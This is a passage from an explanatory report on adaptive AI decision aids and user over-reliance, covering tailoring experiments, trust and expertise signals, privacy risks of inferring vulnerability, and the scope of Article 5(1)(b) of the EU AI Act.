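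The 92% figure probably overstates how well two probes would predict use elsewhere. The ten-minute rate being predicted covered all the questions, including the two probes. The probes were also used only to sort people into the upper or lower half, which is easier than estimating each person's rate.

The second experiment had 526 participants. After two probes, which took about six minutes, the aid classified each person as an over-relier or not. The researchers had derived each group's rules from data in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Over-reliers saw advice immediately when the AI was certain and got none when it was uncertain. The others had to answer before seeing advice on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, and saw it immediately on all other puzzles.

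Participants received the rules for their own group (tailored), the rules for the other group (mismatched), immediate advice on every puzzle, or a random mix. The table gives their accuracy relative to the AI's, in percentage points, with half credit for second-best medicines:

| Version of the aid | Over-reliers: accuracy | Over-reliers: seconds per puzzle | Others: accuracy | Others: seconds per puzzle |
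|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | +3 | 32.5 | +5 | 50.6 |
| Mismatched | −3 | 37.5 | +8 | 39.8 |
| Immediate advice | −3 | 31.0 | +9 | 43.5 |
| Random mix | −10 | 39.1 | +9 | 48.6 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the tailored version than with any other. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions for the other participants or for the sample as a whole (*p* = .11).

The experiment gave the tailored version an unusual advantage. The AI's uncertain recommendations were exactly the wrong ones, so withholding them meant that over-reliers with the tailored version saw no wrong recommendations once the rules took effect. In a real system, confident recommendations are sometimes wrong too, and over-reliers would still see those.

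Tailoring may also have been unnecessary. Careful participants who received the over-reliers' rules did at least as well as those who received the rules designed for them, and were about 11 seconds faster per puzzle. These figures suggest that if everyone had received the over-reliers' rules, average accuracy would have been about 6 points above the AI's, compared with 4 for tailoring. That difference may be due to chance, but an organisation should compare a tailored aid with the best single design available before paying for the extra complexity.

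### Adjusting to expertise or trust

An aid could instead adjust to how much its users know. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) tested two versions of an aid with 11 physicians and 10 medical students, who judged forearm fractures in children. One version recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and explained why. The other, less automated version gave feedback on possibilities the participant wanted to consider. The researchers built errors into 3 of the 12 cases.

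De Vries and colleagues report in their abstract that only novices tended to over-rely on the less automated version. But the difference between the groups on the cases with errors was not significant (*p* = .21), and neither were the other five comparisons. With 21 people, the study had only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that it was underpowered. The text and a note under the results table also give opposite directions for the differences. The study is therefore no firm basis for choosing different designs for novices and experts.

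There is better evidence that people who consider themselves experts respond differently when an aid sometimes withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For one group, the aid withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of the first six. Both groups received advice on the last two.

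Self-rated experts switched to the aid's recommendation 53.3% of the time if the aid had sometimes withheld advice, and 38.2% of the time if it had always given advice. Among other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not significant. The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between experts and others.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results do not show whether withholding it reduces over-reliance. They suggest that withholding it could reduce under-reliance among confident users, but this is uncertain because some recommendations were only as good as the participant's own choice, and rejecting those did no harm.

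Trust is another possible signal. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses with a simulated assistant, and asked them to rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors followed 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

In one version, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever the user's last trust rating was above 8. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. Giving such reasons every time was less helpful, possibly because people stopped reading them closely. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

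Few people would rate their trust after every decision at work, so a practical aid would have to infer it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of each session. None scored above about 0.5 for detecting high or low trust, on a measure that combines missed cases and false detections and on which 1 is perfect.

### How adaptation fails

The most common obstacle is likely to be a lack of data. A radiologist who reads hundreds of images a week may soon see 20 seeded errors, but a customer who asks a bank's chatbot two questions a year will not. The bank also cannot responsibly give customers false financial advice to see who follows it. It could offer a practice exercise with invented accounts, but customers may behave differently when no money is at stake.

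Behaviour can also shift when the aid changes. In the alien experiment, careful participants followed 41% of wrong recommendations with the tailored version and 18% with the random mix. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who saw a mix of designs for longer learned to verify the advice, while some of those who switched early to the tailored version learned to accept it. This analysis was exploratory, but it means an estimate of a person's behaviour from the first few minutes can become wrong because the aid acted on it.

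*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents a method that learns when to offer each person support. Srinivasan and Thomason criticise the method for assuming that people's reliance on a given form of support stays stable. An organisation can check this assumption by measuring reliance again after each change to the aid and keeping a random group of users on the standard design for comparison.

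If the aid stops showing uncertain recommendations to a suspected over-relier, it gets little new evidence of how that person treats wrong advice. Someone who followed two wrong recommendations while tired could still be classed as an over-relier months later. The aid should therefore return to the standard design from time to time and test the person again.

When data on individuals are scarce, starting every new user at the overall average avoids relying on demographics. If an aid relied on age, for example, it might give every new user over 65 extra checks, and those who rarely use it might never build up enough of a record to show that they don't need them. Starting from the overall average makes the first estimates slightly less accurate if the groups really differ, but the estimates soon depend more on a person's own record than on the starting point.

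Users may also resent the checks. In the experiment with meals, people with a high need for cognition gained the most from the forcing designs, but they liked them less than the ordinary designs and trusted the AI less when using them (3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.89). An employee who learns that a colleague can skip the prompts may feel accused of carelessness.

Telling users why the aid treats them differently might help, but it could also embarrass them or teach them how to avoid the checks. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, proposes that automation could model how far it can trust each user and adjust its behavior accordingly. He leaves open whether it should explain its adjustments to the user, though he notes research suggesting that people prefer to know. At work, the case for telling them is strong, because employees cannot challenge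 a trust score they do not know about.

### Responding to distress in a conversation

A conversational assistant often has no record of how a user responds to wrong advice, but it can use what the person has just written. Suppose a woman writes that her husband died last week and asks whether to sell their house this month. The assistant can answer her tax questions in full. Before recommending a sale, it can ask what she wants, tell her whether anything forces her to decide now, and suggest that she talk to someone she trusts.

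These changes are based on the situation she described, not on her being a widow. A woman who was widowed 20 years ago and wants to compare mortgage rates would not need them.

Severe vulnerability is rare in conversations, so many alarms will be false, and the assistant's first response should do little harm if the alarm is false. Asking what the user wants takes only a few seconds. Signs of immediate danger justify a stronger response, such as giving the number of a crisis line.

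The experiments above do not show how well this works. Their participants were solving puzzles, choosing ingredients or making diagnoses. A prompt that helps them think may only burden someone who has not slept for three days. Developers would need to test such responses with clinicians and with people who have been through a crisis.

### The privacy cost of inferring vulnerability

An aid can respond to what a user has just written without keeping a lasting record. The loss of privacy is much greater if the company stores a conclusion such as "recently bereaved, easily persuaded" and uses it in later conversations. The user asked about a house and did not agree to have her mental state assessed.

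Such a label would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell her something. It could also leak, and it could harm her even if wrong. A record of over-reliance at work carries a similar risk, because an employer that collects it to decide who sees a prompt could later use it to decide whom to dismiss.

EU data protection law treats health information as a special category, which an organisation may process only under particular conditions, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone can deduce from other data, so a company cannot assume that an inferred mental health condition falls outside the rules.

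A company can better protect users' privacy by inferring vulnerability only within a conversation and deleting the inference afterwards. It can also bar its advertising and sales teams from using the inference. But an assistant that forgets each conversation cannot detect that someone has been asking it to make every important decision for a month. To detect such patterns, the company should ask users for permission when they are not in distress, and let them see and delete what it has inferred.

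### What Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits

The same inference that helps an assistant protect a vulnerable user could help it exploit her. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some forms of exploitation. The ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system exploits a vulnerability of a person or group.
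2. The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
4. The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because causing the distortion is enough. A clear example would be a chatbot that identifies people in severe debt and presses them to take loans they cannot repay. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

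The ban does not name many of the things that make people vulnerable to over-reliance, such as grief, loneliness and exhaustion. These count only if they amount to a disability, which the Act defines by reference to long-term impairments, or form part of a specific social or economic situation. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. It is unclear whether a recent bereavement could qualify. Article 5(1)(a) separately bans manipulative and deceptive techniques and can protect people whatever the source of their vulnerability, but it too applies only if the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

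Ordinary over-reliance also falls outside Article 5(1)(b). If an older man acts on a chatbot's unintentional mistake about his pension, the system has not exploited his age. For the same reason, the ban would usually not cover an assistant that gives less accurate answers to people with little education, although other laws on discrimination or consumer protection might apply.

The article also does not require a company to look for vulnerable users or adapt its aid to them. It does not forbid adaptation that protects people, so a bank may add a waiting period when a customer describes a crisis. If the bank used that description to offer the customer an expensive loan, it could break the law.
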